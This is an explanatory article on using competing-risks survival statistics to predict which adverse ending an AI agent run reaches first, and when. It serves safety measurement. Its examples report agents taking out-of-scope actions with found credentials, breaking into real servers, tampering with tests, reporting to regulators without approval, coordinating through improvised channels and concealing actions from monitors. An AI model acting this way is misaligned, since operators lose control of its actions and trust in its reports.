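# Predicting which adverse event comes next, and when, from the logs of AI systems

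## What is being predicted, and the terms needed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions. In each round, it runs a command or calls a tool, reads the result, and picks the next action. A task may take hundreds of rounds, and the software around the model logs each one. Competing-risks analysis is the branch of statistics for processes that can end in several ways, where the first ending to occur prevents the others. Applied to agent logs, it estimates which ending will come first and how soon.

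For example, an operator might ask an agent to fix a bug so that a failing test passes, allow it 200 steps, and give it write access to only one repository. The agent may fix the bug and report that it has finished. It may declare the task infeasible and hand it to a person. It may come across a stray password and use it to write to a server outside its permissions, or it may edit the test to make it pass. A monitor may halt the run, or the agent may still be working when the 200 steps run out. Before starting the run, the operator would like to know which of these will happen first, and by what step.

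The question became more practical in 2026, when leading developers disclosed events between May and September in which agents kept acting after reaching the limits of what their operators had approved. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) starts from these events.

Operators usually have only a failure rate to go on. This rate counts a run that ended with a sensible request for help the same as a run that broke into someone's server, so two agents that each fail in 30% of runs can differ in everything the operator cares about. The rate also doesn't show when failures happen. They could all come in the first ten steps or mostly near the end, and someone deciding how long to leave the agent alone needs to know which. The rate also applies to only one budget (the largest number of steps, tokens or minutes a run may use), and you can't calculate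 the risk at each step from that single rate.

### Runs, clocks, risk sets and censoring

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the start to the end or to the last moment in the log. The clock is the unit used to measure time within a run, such as steps, tool calls, tokens or minutes. *Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006), a survey for reliability engineers, allows operating hours, cycles, kilometres driven and even the length of a crack, because the theory requires only a measure that never decreases as calendar time passes. A risk per tool call and a risk per minute can be compared only after both are expressed in the same unit. The formulas below use steps, t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

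An event type is a category of logged event, such as "completed" or "out-of-scope action" (an action with an effect outside what the operator permitted). Statisticians also call an event type a "cause", a term that comes from causes of death, and "cause-specific" means "for one event type". T is the step at which a run has its first event, and k is the type of that event. A competing event prevents another event from happening first, or from happening at all.

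The analyst has to decide which events count as the end of a run, because the log alone does not determine this. Bouke counts an out-of-scope action as an ending only if it takes effect. If a permission check blocks the attempt, Bouke treats the run as continuing and records the attempt as an intermediate event.

The risk set at step t consists of the runs that are still going and under observation just before that step. An event of any type removes a run from the set. *Competing risks and the clinical community* explains that, in medicine, a patient who has already failed from one cause is no longer at risk of the others. Likewise, a run that completed its task at step 40 is not in the risk set for test tampering at step 41.

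Censoring is the end of observation before any event. The agent that is still at work when its 200 steps run out is the plain case: all the log shows is that T is greater than 200. Survival methods can use such a run, because it was at risk for 200 steps and nothing happened, but they lean on an assumption. Censoring must be independent, meaning that the runs that drop out of view would have gone on to face the same hazards as comparable runs still in view. A budget that the operator fixed in advance meets this condition. A monitor that halts whichever runs look worst does not, if the analyst files its halts under censoring, because those runs were probably about to do something different from the rest. Censoring of that kind is informative. (Bouke avoids the problem, on paper, by making a monitor's halt an event type of its own.)

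Competing events are different from censoring. When the event of interest is an out-of-scope action, a run cut off at step 200 is censored because it might have gone out of scope at step 210, whereas a run that completed at step 40 has had a competing event and can no longer go out of scope. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) note in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* that treating competing events as censoring is a common mistake in medicine, and that it makes the risk of the event of interest look too high.

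### Hazard, survival and cumulative incidence

The cause-specific hazard is the probability that an event of type k happens now, among runs that have had no event so far:

h_k(t) = P(T = t and the event is of type k, given T ≥ t)

When time is measured continuously, for example in minutes, the hazard is a rate per unit of time and can exceed one. If time is counted in steps instead, the hazard is the probability that the event happens at a given step, among the runs that reached that step.

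Event-free survival, S(t), is the probability that no event of any type has happened by step t. It starts at S(0) = 1, and each step multiplies it by the chance of getting through that step with nothing happening:

S(t) = S(t−1) × [1 − h_1(t) − h_2(t) − …]

"Survival" is a misleading word here because the events include successful completion. A run that finishes its task is no longer event-free, so a low S(t) may mean that the agent finishes quickly.

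Cumulative incidence is the quantity the operator was asking about. F_k(t) is the probability that an event of type k has happened, as the first event, by step t. It is the sum over all steps u up to t of S(u−1) times h_k(u):

F_k(t) = S(0)·h_k(1) + S(1)·h_k(2) + … + S(t−1)·h_k(t)

Each term in the sum is the probability that the first event is of type k and happens at step u. For this, the run has to get through u−1 steps with no event and then have a type k event at step u. A run can have its first event at only one step, so the probabilities add. *Importance of competing risks in the analysis of anti-epileptic drug failure* uses the same product of survival and hazard for patients who stop taking a drug for different reasons. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (2026) points out that the incidences of all the event types add up to the overall risk of any event.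 S(t) plus all the F_k(t) must therefore equal one at every step, which is a useful check on the calculations.

Why not just report the hazard? Suppose the hazard of an out-of-scope action is 1% at every step, and suppose for the moment that nothing else can end the run. Then the probability that it has happened by step 69 is

1 − 0.99^69 ≈ 0.50

A hazard of one in a hundred per step grows to about an even chance of at least one error over a long enough run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that with a 0.99 chance of getting each step right, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps. The paper treats this figure only as a baseline, because agents sometimes recover from errors and one error can make the next more likely.

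A run can also end in completion. If completion also has a hazard of 1% per step, the probability of an out-of-scope action by step 69 drops from 0.50 to about 0.38. If completion has a hazard of 5%, it drops to about 0.16. The out-of-scope hazard is 1% in all three cases, but as more runs complete, fewer remain in which an out-of-scope action can occur. An analyst who treated completed runs as censored would report 0.50 in all three cases, which is the overestimate that Sierra and colleagues warn about.

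So F_k(t) depends on the hazard of every event type, and a change in the incidence of one type does not prove that its own hazard has changed. The ratio between the hazards is also an inadequate summary, because two agents can have the same ratio while one reaches an ending much sooner. Bouke compares two agents over ten attempts. For each agent, the hazards of completion and of escape from scope are equal, so either ending is equally likely to come first. With both hazards at 0.01, the probability of an escape within ten attempts is 0.091 (0.092 in the preprint). With both at 0.10, it is 0.446.

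*Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, a paper on causes of death, recommends hazards for studying what drives an event and cumulative incidence for prognosis and decisions. An engineer trying to find out when in a run agents start editing tests therefore needs the hazard, h_k(t), while the operator choosing a budget needs the cumulative incidence, F_k(t).

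### Where the methods come from

Lindqvist traces the subject to 1760, when Daniel Bernoulli tried to separate the risk of dying of smallpox from the risk of dying of other causes. Demographers and actuaries took up the same problem and called it multiple-decrement analysis. Reliability engineers study a version of it too. One data set Lindqvist mentions records the breaking strength of wire connections and whether each broke at the bonded end or along the wire.

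*The Analysis of Failure Times in the Presence of Competing Risks* (Prentice, Kalbfleisch, Peterson and three co-authors, 1978) built the analysis on cause-specific hazards, which the observed data determine. It dropped the long-standing assumption that each unit has a hidden failure time for every cause, of which we observe only the smallest. Under that assumption, a person would have a smallpox date and a heart-disease date, and die on the earlier one. Many different arrangements of the hidden times produce the same observed data, so we cannot tell them apart from the data without extra assumptions about how the causes depend on one another.

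In the same year, Aalen and Johansen published the standard method for estimating cumulative incidence from censored data without assuming a particular shape for the hazards. *Efficient Cumulative Incidence Estimation in Biobank Studies* (2026) still treats it as the classical estimator to improve on. Although these methods are well established, Sierra and colleagues complain that people who build medical risk models still largely ignore competing risks nearly fifty years later.

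### How far they have reached AI agents

Survival analysis was first applied to AI agents with a single event type, failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked at data from the evaluation organisation METR on how success falls as tasks get longer, and proposed that a constant hazard could explain it. Task length is measured by the time a human would need. If a long task is a chain of equal subtasks, each with the same independent chance of ending the attempt, then success declines exponentially with length, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. One testable prediction is that an agent succeeds 80% of the time at about a third of that length. Later analyses preferred a declining hazard, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that curves of success against task length cannot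 show which is right. None of these works distinguishes between the ways an agent can fail.

Other studies take a different event and follow it through a log or a conversation:

- *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) counts rounds of adversarial conversation until a model first abandons an answer it had right, and stops watching after eight rounds.
- *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts the attack strategies that an agent resists before one of them gets it to help with a harmful request.
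- Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, put agents in a delayed-gratification task and model the first step at which an agent claims its reward too early, with censoring at step 20.
- Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, do the same with a simulated marshmallow and a clock of minutes.

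A single event type is reasonable for the marshmallow example, where the only alternative to eating is waiting, but it is a poor fit for the agent with a bug to fix, which can end its own run in at least four ways.

A few works get closer. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models an agent's run as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and gives the chain two final states, success and fatal failure. Its central curve, the probability of reaching success within d steps, is the cumulative incidence of success. On the half of the traces held out for testing, the predicted and observed curves never differed by more than 0.053. But the traces came from seven controlled set-ups, raw trajectories from the well-known agent benchmarks are left for later work, and the model groups all bad endings into one state. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026)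 models two rival endings for 261 code contributions written with AI help, which a maintainer either merges or closes. But the time it models is how long a contribution waits for a decision, not what an agent does during a run.

Bouke's preprint, dated 1 October 2026, describes the full set of competing outcomes. At each attempt, a run either continues or ends in one of three ways: authorised completion, a safe stop (the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a person), or an escape from scope. A monitor that can halt runs adds a fourth ending, and runs still going when the budget is spent are censored. Bouke says that the formula for cumulative incidence is old and that the new part is the choice of endings and the use of the budget as exposure. The preprint offers a framework but no estimates, and it tests the estimator only through a correctness check with a small local model.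 An audit in the same preprint found no published agent evaluation, in the literature Bouke searched, that records everything the estimator needs.

### Three uses, and what each assumes

People use an estimated F_k(t) in three ways, which are easy to confuse because the curve looks the same in each.

A modest use is to describe past runs, for example by reporting what share of last month's runs had gone out of scope by step 50. This requires correct labels and independent censoring. A budget that the operator fixed beforehand is enough to make the censoring independent, and Bouke points out that this holds whether or not the agent knows its budget.

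Forecasting under unchanged conditions applies the same estimates to a future period, such as next month. It needs everything that description needs, and it also needs the hazards to stay the same, which requires the same agent, a similar mix of tasks, and the same tools, monitoring and budget. People are most likely to make mistakes about the budget. Suppose an operator has a curve from runs with 100 steps and wants to know what would happen with 20. Reading that curve at step 20 involves no extrapolation, but the result may be wrong because an agent that knows it has two steps left may behave differently from one that knows it has 82 left. Bouke concludes that estimates made under one budget do not carry over to another without a model of how the hazards depend on the steps remaining.

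Operators most want to predict what a change would do, and this requires by far the strongest assumptions. Setting one hazard to zero in the formula and recomputing assumes that the other hazards stay the same. Prentice and colleagues objected in 1978 that the question of what failure rate would remain after some causes are removed is "not well posed until a mechanism for cause removal is specified". For example, there are many ways to stop agents from editing tests, and they may change the other hazards.

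Even a correct prediction about incidence can be misleading. Sierra and colleagues imagine a cancer therapy that has no effect on the cancer but raises the risk of death from heart disease. Fewer patients die of cancer because more die of heart disease first. Similarly, a monitor that halted runs at random would lower the incidence of both out-of-scope actions and completed tasks, without making the agent safer at a given step.

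An experiment that Bouke discusses shows how hard it is to explain a change from totals alone. The benchmark ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When OpenAI's GPT-5 could flag a task for a person, its cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Flagging may have ended runs that would otherwise have gone on to cheat, or having the option may have made the model less likely to cheat at every step. The recompute-the-formula method assumes the first explanation, but Bouke notes that the published totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

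*A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (Klippert, Friedrich and Pauly, 2026) lists the conditions that must hold before a difference between two cumulative incidences counts as the effect of a treatment. The guide is about medicine, but the same conditions apply when the treatment is a change to an AI system, such as adding a monitor. The treatment must be one definite thing, so a monitor with two different alarm thresholds is two treatments. Every kind of task must have had some chance of running with the treatment and some chance of running without it. Nothing unrecorded may influence both which runs got the treatment and how they ended, as would happen if operators switched the monitor on only for jobs that worried them. Finally, the treatment of one run must not affect the outcome of another.

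Random assignment accounts for hidden influences, and someone who can rerun the same task a hundred times has less reason to skip it than a hospital does. But random assignment does not stop runs from affecting one another. Bouke counts seven disclosed incidents involving several agents, and in all seven the agents improvised a shared channel that nobody had meant to provide.

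## Turning logs into event records

An agent's log is a transcript of commands, tool results, error messages and timestamps. The formulas for hazard and cumulative incidence require the step and type of each run's first event. Converting the transcript into a table of these values takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the resulting estimates.

Suppose the operator of the bug-fixing agent has logged 1,000 runs, each with a budget of 200 steps. This data set and all counts from it are invented.

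### Runs, clocks and starting points

Software often restarts a task, which can make it unclear where one run ends and the next begins. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a setting for retries after an error, documented in UK AISI's *inspect ai*. If a run crashes at step 90 and the agent starts again with no memory of the crash, there are two runs, and observation of the first stops at step 90. If the agent resumes from a saved state, it is still the same run, and the step count continues from 90. Keeping only the attempt that finished is a mistake, because it discards 90 steps in which the agent could have gone wrong, along with anything it did in them. Runs of the same task should also share a label, since the task's difficulty affects all of them.

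Next the analyst picks a clock, the unit for measuring time between events. Inspect alone suggests six options, since it accepts limits on messages, turns, tokens, clock time, working time and cost. Steps are easy to count, but one step may read a short file while another runs a script containing ten risky commands. Tokens measure how much text the model produces, so an agent that reasons at length before each action will have a low risk per token even if it behaves no better. If the clock is minutes, the time a step takes depends partly on how busy the servers are.

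Inspect's working time is meant to keep waiting from distorting when events appear to happen. UK AISI's *inspect ai.util* defines it as clock time minus waiting, such as the wait before a retry when a model provider limits the request rate. If an agent goes out of scope after 30 minutes, 20 of which it spent waiting, the event falls at minute 30 in clock time and minute 10 in working time. Working time can still be inaccurate, because the timer stops during any known wait and misses work that a parallel sub-agent does in the meantime. With some providers, it also includes the model client's retries, according to UK AISI's *setting limits*.

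No single unit of time suits every purpose, but an operator who sets budgets in steps will probably want to measure time in steps. Bouke requires only that the analyst choose the unit in advance and apply it the same way in every condition.

A reasonable starting point for the clock is the agent's first action after it receives the task, because the agent can't do anything wrong while the software is still setting up. If a run is only observed from a later step, say because the logging service started at step 30, it should join the risk set at that step. Had the run ended at step 12, it would not have been observed, so counting its first 29 steps as safe would make the early hazard look too low.

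### Which events end a run

Bouke gives each step a one-letter code. The table below applies his codes to the invented runs.

| Code | What happened | Ends the run? | Invented runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | The agent completed the task within its permissions | Yes | 600 |
| G | Safe stop: the agent declared the task infeasible or handed it over | Yes | 120 |
| E | An out-of-scope action took effect | Yes | 40 |
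| X | Another ending, here test tampering | Yes | 60 |
| D | A monitor halted the run | Yes | 30 |
| None | The run reached step 200 with no ending | Censored | 150 |
| A | The environment blocked an out-of-scope attempt | No | – |
| R | An ordinary step | No | – |

The operator's old failure rate for these runs would be 40%, which is everything except S. More than two thirds of those failures are safe stops or runs that simply ran out of steps. (Filing the 150 unfinished runs under censoring is the usual choice, though whether it is harmless depends on how the agent behaves near its limit.)

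An event that "ends the run" ends it only in the analysis. An agent that edits a test at step 70 may keep working until step 130 and report success. If the question is what happened first, the run ends at step 70 with code X, whatever final status the software assigned. This rule loses information when the agent later decides to stop what it was doing. In one case that Bouke audited, an Anthropic research model broke into a machine, realised that the machine had nothing to do with its exercise, and stopped the attack. The table records only the first event, the break-in, so Bouke records the stop in a separate field.

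Intent doesn't affect how an event is coded either. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 describes an agent that reported wrongdoing to regulators and the media on its own initiative. Bouke codes this as E, even though it resembles handing a problem to a person, because the operator had not approved the route.

Even the person who wrote the codes can find them hard to apply. Google's Gemini broke into three real systems during an evaluation and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. Bouke treats this as a safe stop, but his table of incidents also records an out-of-scope effect, and under the first-event rule the case should be coded as that effect instead.

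### One run, row by row

Here is run 412 from the invented data set. It has 200 rows, one per step, and the table groups the uneventful ones.

| Step | What happened | Code | Did an out-of-scope attempt take effect? | Stop requested? | Stop honoured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | Reads code, runs tests | R | – | No | – |
| 61 | Tries to write to a server with a password it found; the permission check refuses | A | No | No | – |
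| 62–118 | Goes back to the bug | R | – | No | – |
| 119 | Issues the command to give up; the software returns an error | R | – | Yes | No |
| 120–199 | Keeps working | R | – | No | – |
| 200 | Last step of the budget; no ending | R, then censored | – | No | – |

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* also fits its hazard model to data with one row per agent per step. This layout makes the risk sets easy to build, because the risk set at step 61 is every run with a row for that step.

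A log that stored only final statuses would record run 412 as "failed", omitting that the agent tried once to exceed its permissions, was refused, and later tried to quit at step 119, with 81 steps left. Coding step 119 as a safe stop would also be wrong, because the run continued and the agent could still have gone out of scope at step 150. Bouke therefore separates the probability that an agent asks to stop, q, from the hazard of actually stopping. The two are equal only if the software grants every request.

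This has happened in real data. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, failed because of a misconfiguration, and tried to give up seven more times, but its recorded rate of safe stopping was zero.

When a transcript grows too long, the software may replace the early part with a summary. Each replacement should also have a code, as an event that doesn't end the run. In an experiment that Bouke cites, agents lost control in 87% of runs when the summary left out the limits on what they were authorised to do. Without a record of the summaries, an analyst would see the hazard jump but couldn't link it to them.

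### Attempts and effects

Two things have to happen before an out-of-scope action takes effect. The agent has to try, and the environment has to let it succeed. Bouke writes the hazard of E as a product:

e(t) = a(t) × b(t)

Here a(t) is the probability that a run still going at step t makes an out-of-scope attempt at that step, and b(t) is the probability that such an attempt takes effect. The equation is exact as long as both probabilities refer to the same runs with the same history, because the chance of two things happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first.

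Suppose the agents in the invented data made 160 out-of-scope attempts, of which 40 took effect and 120 were blocked. Then b is about 0.25 overall. If the log left out the blocks, the analyst would see only the 40 effects, which could come from 40 attempts in an environment that stops nothing or from 4,000 attempts in one that stops 99% of them. In the first case the operator urgently needs better permissions, while in the second the operator has an agent that keeps attempting out-of-scope actions.

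Recording blocked attempts as well as successful ones lets us separate a, the probability of an attempt at step t, from b, the probability that an attempt succeeds. The probability of a blocked attempt is a(1 − b), and the probability of a successful one is ab. These add up to a, and dividing ab by a gives b.

Few published studies allow the calculation. Bouke found one in which agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, and another in which 23 of 25 runs contained an attempt and 3 contained an effect. The implied yields of 50% and 13% are probably higher than the chance that any single attempt succeeds, because they count runs rather than attempts. If an agent was blocked nine times and succeeded on the tenth try, the run counts as one attempt and one effect.

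The split can also explain results that seem to conflict. One experiment compared low and maximal reasoning effort over 840 runs and found no unauthorised tool calls at either level. But in OpenAI's report on its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face, the share of agents joining an unsanctioned message board rose with reasoning effort, from about zero to about 7%. Bouke suggests that the software in the first experiment blocked every prohibited call. If b is zero, there are no violations whatever the value of a, and the agents did probe the rules more often at maximal effort. He labels this an interpretation, and the two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

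Bouke says that a and b each depend on both the agent and the environment, so it is a mistake to read a as a property of the agent and b as a property of the environment. How often an agent tries depends on what the environment offers it and what happened to its earlier attempts, and how often it succeeds depends on which attempts it chooses. If an operator closes the server that run 412 tried to reach, attempts on that server will fail, and the agent may then give up or turn to a file-sharing site that is still open. Halving the yield of today's attempts therefore won't necessarily halve e.

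A designed experiment can hold a or b constant. In a study that Bouke discusses, the tools for crossing the boundary always worked, so b was one. Restoring the original statement of the boundary reduced the rate of loss of control from 62% to 0%. Because b was fixed, the whole drop came from a.

### What published evaluations record

Bouke searched for public material from January 2025 to September 2026 and identified 22 incidents and 102 evaluations in which an agent acts over several steps. He checked whether the published record for each contained the data needed to estimate a hazard.

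| What the evaluation recorded | Out of 102 |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect or a broken specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as a first-class outcome, meaning a category of its own | 26 |
| Both of the above | 20 |
| Blocked attempts kept apart from effects, at least partly | 23 |
| Budget exhaustion merged with failure | 79 |
| No statement of whether the agent knew its budget | 90 |
| Step-by-step logs released, at least in part | 26 |

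The 79 matter most for survival methods. If an evaluation reports "failed" both for runs that went wrong at step 20 and for runs that were still going at the limit, nobody can work out how many runs were at risk at step 21. The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time. None recorded everything the full estimate requires. The reasoning-effort experiment with 840 runs came closest. It recorded attempts separately from effects, and exhaustion separately from failure, but had no code for stopping.

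The 22 incident reports have different gaps. Nine leave it unclear whether the agent could have done its task without exceeding its permissions, and five don't mention stopping. In 19 of the reports, an environment meant to be isolated had an open route to the internet. None gives the number of blocked attempts before the successful one, so they are little help in estimating how often agents try.

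A second coder, working blind, repeated part of the audit to check how reliable these counts are. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between coders, where 0 means they agree no more than chance and 1 means they agree on everything. For incidents, kappa was 0.74 on whether several agents coordinated, 0.62 on safe stopping and only 0.33 on whether the task was feasible. For a sample of 30 evaluations, the coders agreed on the attempt unit half the time. They agreed more often on whether an evaluation coded safe stopping at all (87%, kappa 0.73).

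A third pass through the sources for 50 of the evaluations changed the first coder's answer in 108 of 550 decisions, about one in five. The other 52 evaluations still have only one coder's answers. Bouke also recounted with every doubtful answer resolved one way and then the other. The broad picture stayed the same, although the number of evaluations that merge exhaustion with failure could be as high as 90, and the number with safe stopping as a separate outcome could be as high as 44.

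Some of the counts are also less certain than they look. Bouke recorded evaluations that never mentioned exhaustion as making no distinction, so the 79 include evaluations that didn't address the issue as well as those that actually merged the categories. The 87 combine reaching a real server with gaming a test, which are quite different. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and Bouke built the model before grading the literature on whether it supplies what the model requires. He acknowledges this problem and has published the coded answers so that others can check them. The exact figures could easily shift by ten, but the claim that agent evaluations rarely keep the necessary records seems safe.

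### The minimum record

From the gaps, Bouke derives a standard. Each step of each run gets one row with these fields:

- labels for the run, the scenario, the model, the agent, and any group of runs that share a task or work together
- whether the task can be done within scope, only outside it, or not at all, decided by a written rule
- the budget, and whether the agent knows it
- the step number, in a stated unit
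- the event code
- whether an out-of-scope attempt took effect
- whether the agent asked to stop, and whether the software honoured the request
- whether a monitor was absent, only watching, or ended the run at this step
- what followed an out-of-scope effect, such as detection, repair or a late stop
- whether the run ended in an event or was censored at the budget
- where to find the raw log

Incident reports need a shorter list of details: whether the task was possible within scope, whether the agent had a way to stop and used it, how the environment allowed the action, how many agents took part and through what channel, and the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure.

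The pointer to the raw log may be the most useful field, since codes go out of date and somebody will want to recode the events. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. One of its examples is a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the surrounding software never showed it all the error messages. A table of event codes would not distinguish that run from other failures.

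### Late, wrong and missing entries

Reviewers often detect an event well after it happens. A reviewer reading the logs overnight may find that a run marked "completed" at step 150 had written to a forbidden server at step 40. The event belongs at step 40. Recording it at step 150 would make the 110 steps after the event look safe and move the hazard to a part of the run where nothing happened.

Delays between an event and its detection cause a different error. The most recent runs generally look safer than they are because fewer people have had time to examine them. For example, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, but OpenAI didn't detect this until 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September. An analyst tallying June's runs in July would have counted that run as clean. Keeping both the event date and the detection date lets the analyst correct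 the count later.

Automated monitors alone won't close the gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Events that people must notice will tend to be reported later than events that trigger an alarm, so a recent data set can misstate the mix of event types as well as the total.

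Some entries have the right time but the wrong event type. Operators with thousands of long logs often have a language model assign the codes, and even a small error rate greatly distorts the data on rare events. Of the 1,000 invented runs, 40 had an out-of-scope effect. Suppose the labelling model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 960. It then flags 36 true cases and about 19 false ones, so the recorded share is 5.5% instead of 4%, and about a third of the flagged runs had no such effect. These errors also distort the data on other event types. If the model flags a harmless command at step 30 of a run that completed at step 90, the run leaves every risk set after step 30 and its completion is not counted.

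Where possible, events should be coded from the state of the environment, such as whether a file on the server changed. Of the 87 evaluations in Bouke's audit that coded an out-of-scope effect or a broken specification, 39 relied on the environment alone, 21 on a judge alone and 23 on both. A judge is hard to avoid for some types of event. For example, deciding whether an edit to a test was tampering or a legitimate fix takes interpretation. In such cases, it is sensible to have people recode a random sample and to report the error rates.

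Events that the log misses are the hardest to handle. Suppose a monitor that observes without intervening detects 30 of the 40 out-of-scope effects. The other ten runs are recorded as completions or safe stops, so the incidence of out-of-scope effects is understated and the incidences of those other outcomes are inflated. If the monitor missed events at random, dividing 30 by the detection rate of 0.75 would recover the total. But an agent may hide what it is doing, and detection is then least likely in the runs that matter.

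Bouke treats concealment from a monitor that only watches as a missing-data problem. The concealment makes the record wrong and biases the estimates of a and e downward. Concealment from a monitor that can halt runs changes the course of the run, because it lowers the hazard of D and the run continues, with further chances to go out of scope. He insists that an analysis keep the two cases separate.

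Reading an agent's reasoning can help find hidden events. Ezell et al. describe an OpenAI agent that wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests. But they also cite the finding that penalising a model for such thoughts can lead it to hide the behaviour. A developer who trains against the log may therefore make the log look cleaner without reducing the hazard.

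### Public incident databases

Anyone without access to an operator's logs has to work from public reports, which several databases collect. These databases list cases in which something went wrong but don't count the runs in which nothing did. Without that count, there is no risk set from which to estimate a hazard, and coding the reports differently can't supply one.

Incident reports occasionally include a denominator. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack gives 898 evaluation tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and states that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Bouke calculates from this that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This ratio compares tasks and can't be converted into a risk per step because nobody published the number of steps.

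In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the limits of their database. They gathered 602 candidate reports about AI agents, merged duplicates, and kept 487 records. Among the 336 in which a generative system itself took the action, 81 (24%) involved harm to a real party. That percentage is not a failure rate, because it mostly reflects how many security researchers publish. Researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities make up 285 of the 487 records, and only 5 of those 285 involved real harm. Removing the ten largest sources raises the 24% to 40%.

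*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) breaks a raw incident count into three parts: how often people report an incident, how widely people use the systems, and how often each use does harm. A rise in the count could come from any of the three. The usual way to account for how widely the systems are used is an exposure proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the missing number at risk.

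Their main example concerns US conversations in which someone seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Working mostly from OpenAI's published percentages and estimates of user numbers, they calculate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. By these estimates, harm rose while harm per conversation fell by nearly half. The estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. When the researchers put rough uncertainties on the four figures, the conclusion that conversations were increasing and harm per conversation was falling got a weight of only 58.6%.

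The incident databases helped little with those estimates, except to set a lower bound, because the true harm can't be smaller than the harm already recorded. That lower bound can also change sharply from one year to the next. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching cases and found 2 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. It estimated that they involved 2 harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described a general pattern instead of a single event.

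Late reports call for another correction, nowcasting, which estimates what the count for a recent period will be once the stragglers arrive. In its simplest form:

estimated total = incidents reported so far ÷ share of reports that normally arrive in the time elapsed

If a database holds 6 incidents for last month and only 20% of reports usually arrive within a month, nowcasting gives an estimate of 30. This requires reliable data on reporting delays. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), a study of a political violence database, measured them by comparing weekly snapshots from June 2024 to June 2025 and noting the week in which each event first appeared. It stresses that nowcasting also requires understanding what causes the delays. Nowcasting can't recover incidents that are never reported, because they have no reporting delay to measure.

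*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to apply these corrections to AI. It applies disease surveillance methods to the AI Incident Database, which collects mainly media reports. The procedure corrects monthly counts for delay, divides them by an exposure proxy where one exists, and adjusts for media attention with Google search data. It then sorts each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

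Self-driving cars allowed a rare check, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and to declare the miles driven. If the corrected database were a good guide, it should have moved with the official record. It barely did. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, and shifting one against the other by up to six months raised it only to 0.199. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, where chance alone would give 9.7%, for a kappa of 0.062. (The paper counts 85 months of overlap, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.)

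In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but in the incident database the months after the suspension look worse than the months before, because the story was in the news.

The test is slightly unfair because the database also counts events that aren't collisions. Its most serious self-driving entries include a navigation app that sent drivers towards wildfires and allegations that Tesla misdescribed its software. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from comparing two types of event, a coding problem like the first one in this section's table of endings. But a forecaster who had only the database could not have known any of this.

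Dividing incidents by miles driven helps separate changes in risk from changes in exposure, but a few dozen cases can show only so much. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database lists 39 incidents, and autonomous vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California, which gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. Monthly counts were flat while the rate per mile declined. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents reflect more driving rather than more dangerous driving. However, the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and some of the incidents happened outside California.

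No official record exists for deepfakes, and the exposure proxy is much weaker. It counts the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave to eight deepfake tools, with older stars counting for less. Adjusted for this proxy, the risk stepped up in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed up for 43 months. The step appeared under many different settings, but it is still measured relative to GitHub stars. In the last eight months of the data, incidents ran at their highest level yet, 13.2 a month, while the adjusted risk was back near its average because the stars had multiplied. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk itself fell or only appeared to because the number of stars grew so much.

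They conclude that a panel of experts should declare the phase, using the statistics as evidence. In their demonstration for self-driving cars, they interpreted the reports themselves and already knew the history, so whether a panel would do better than the formula remains untested.

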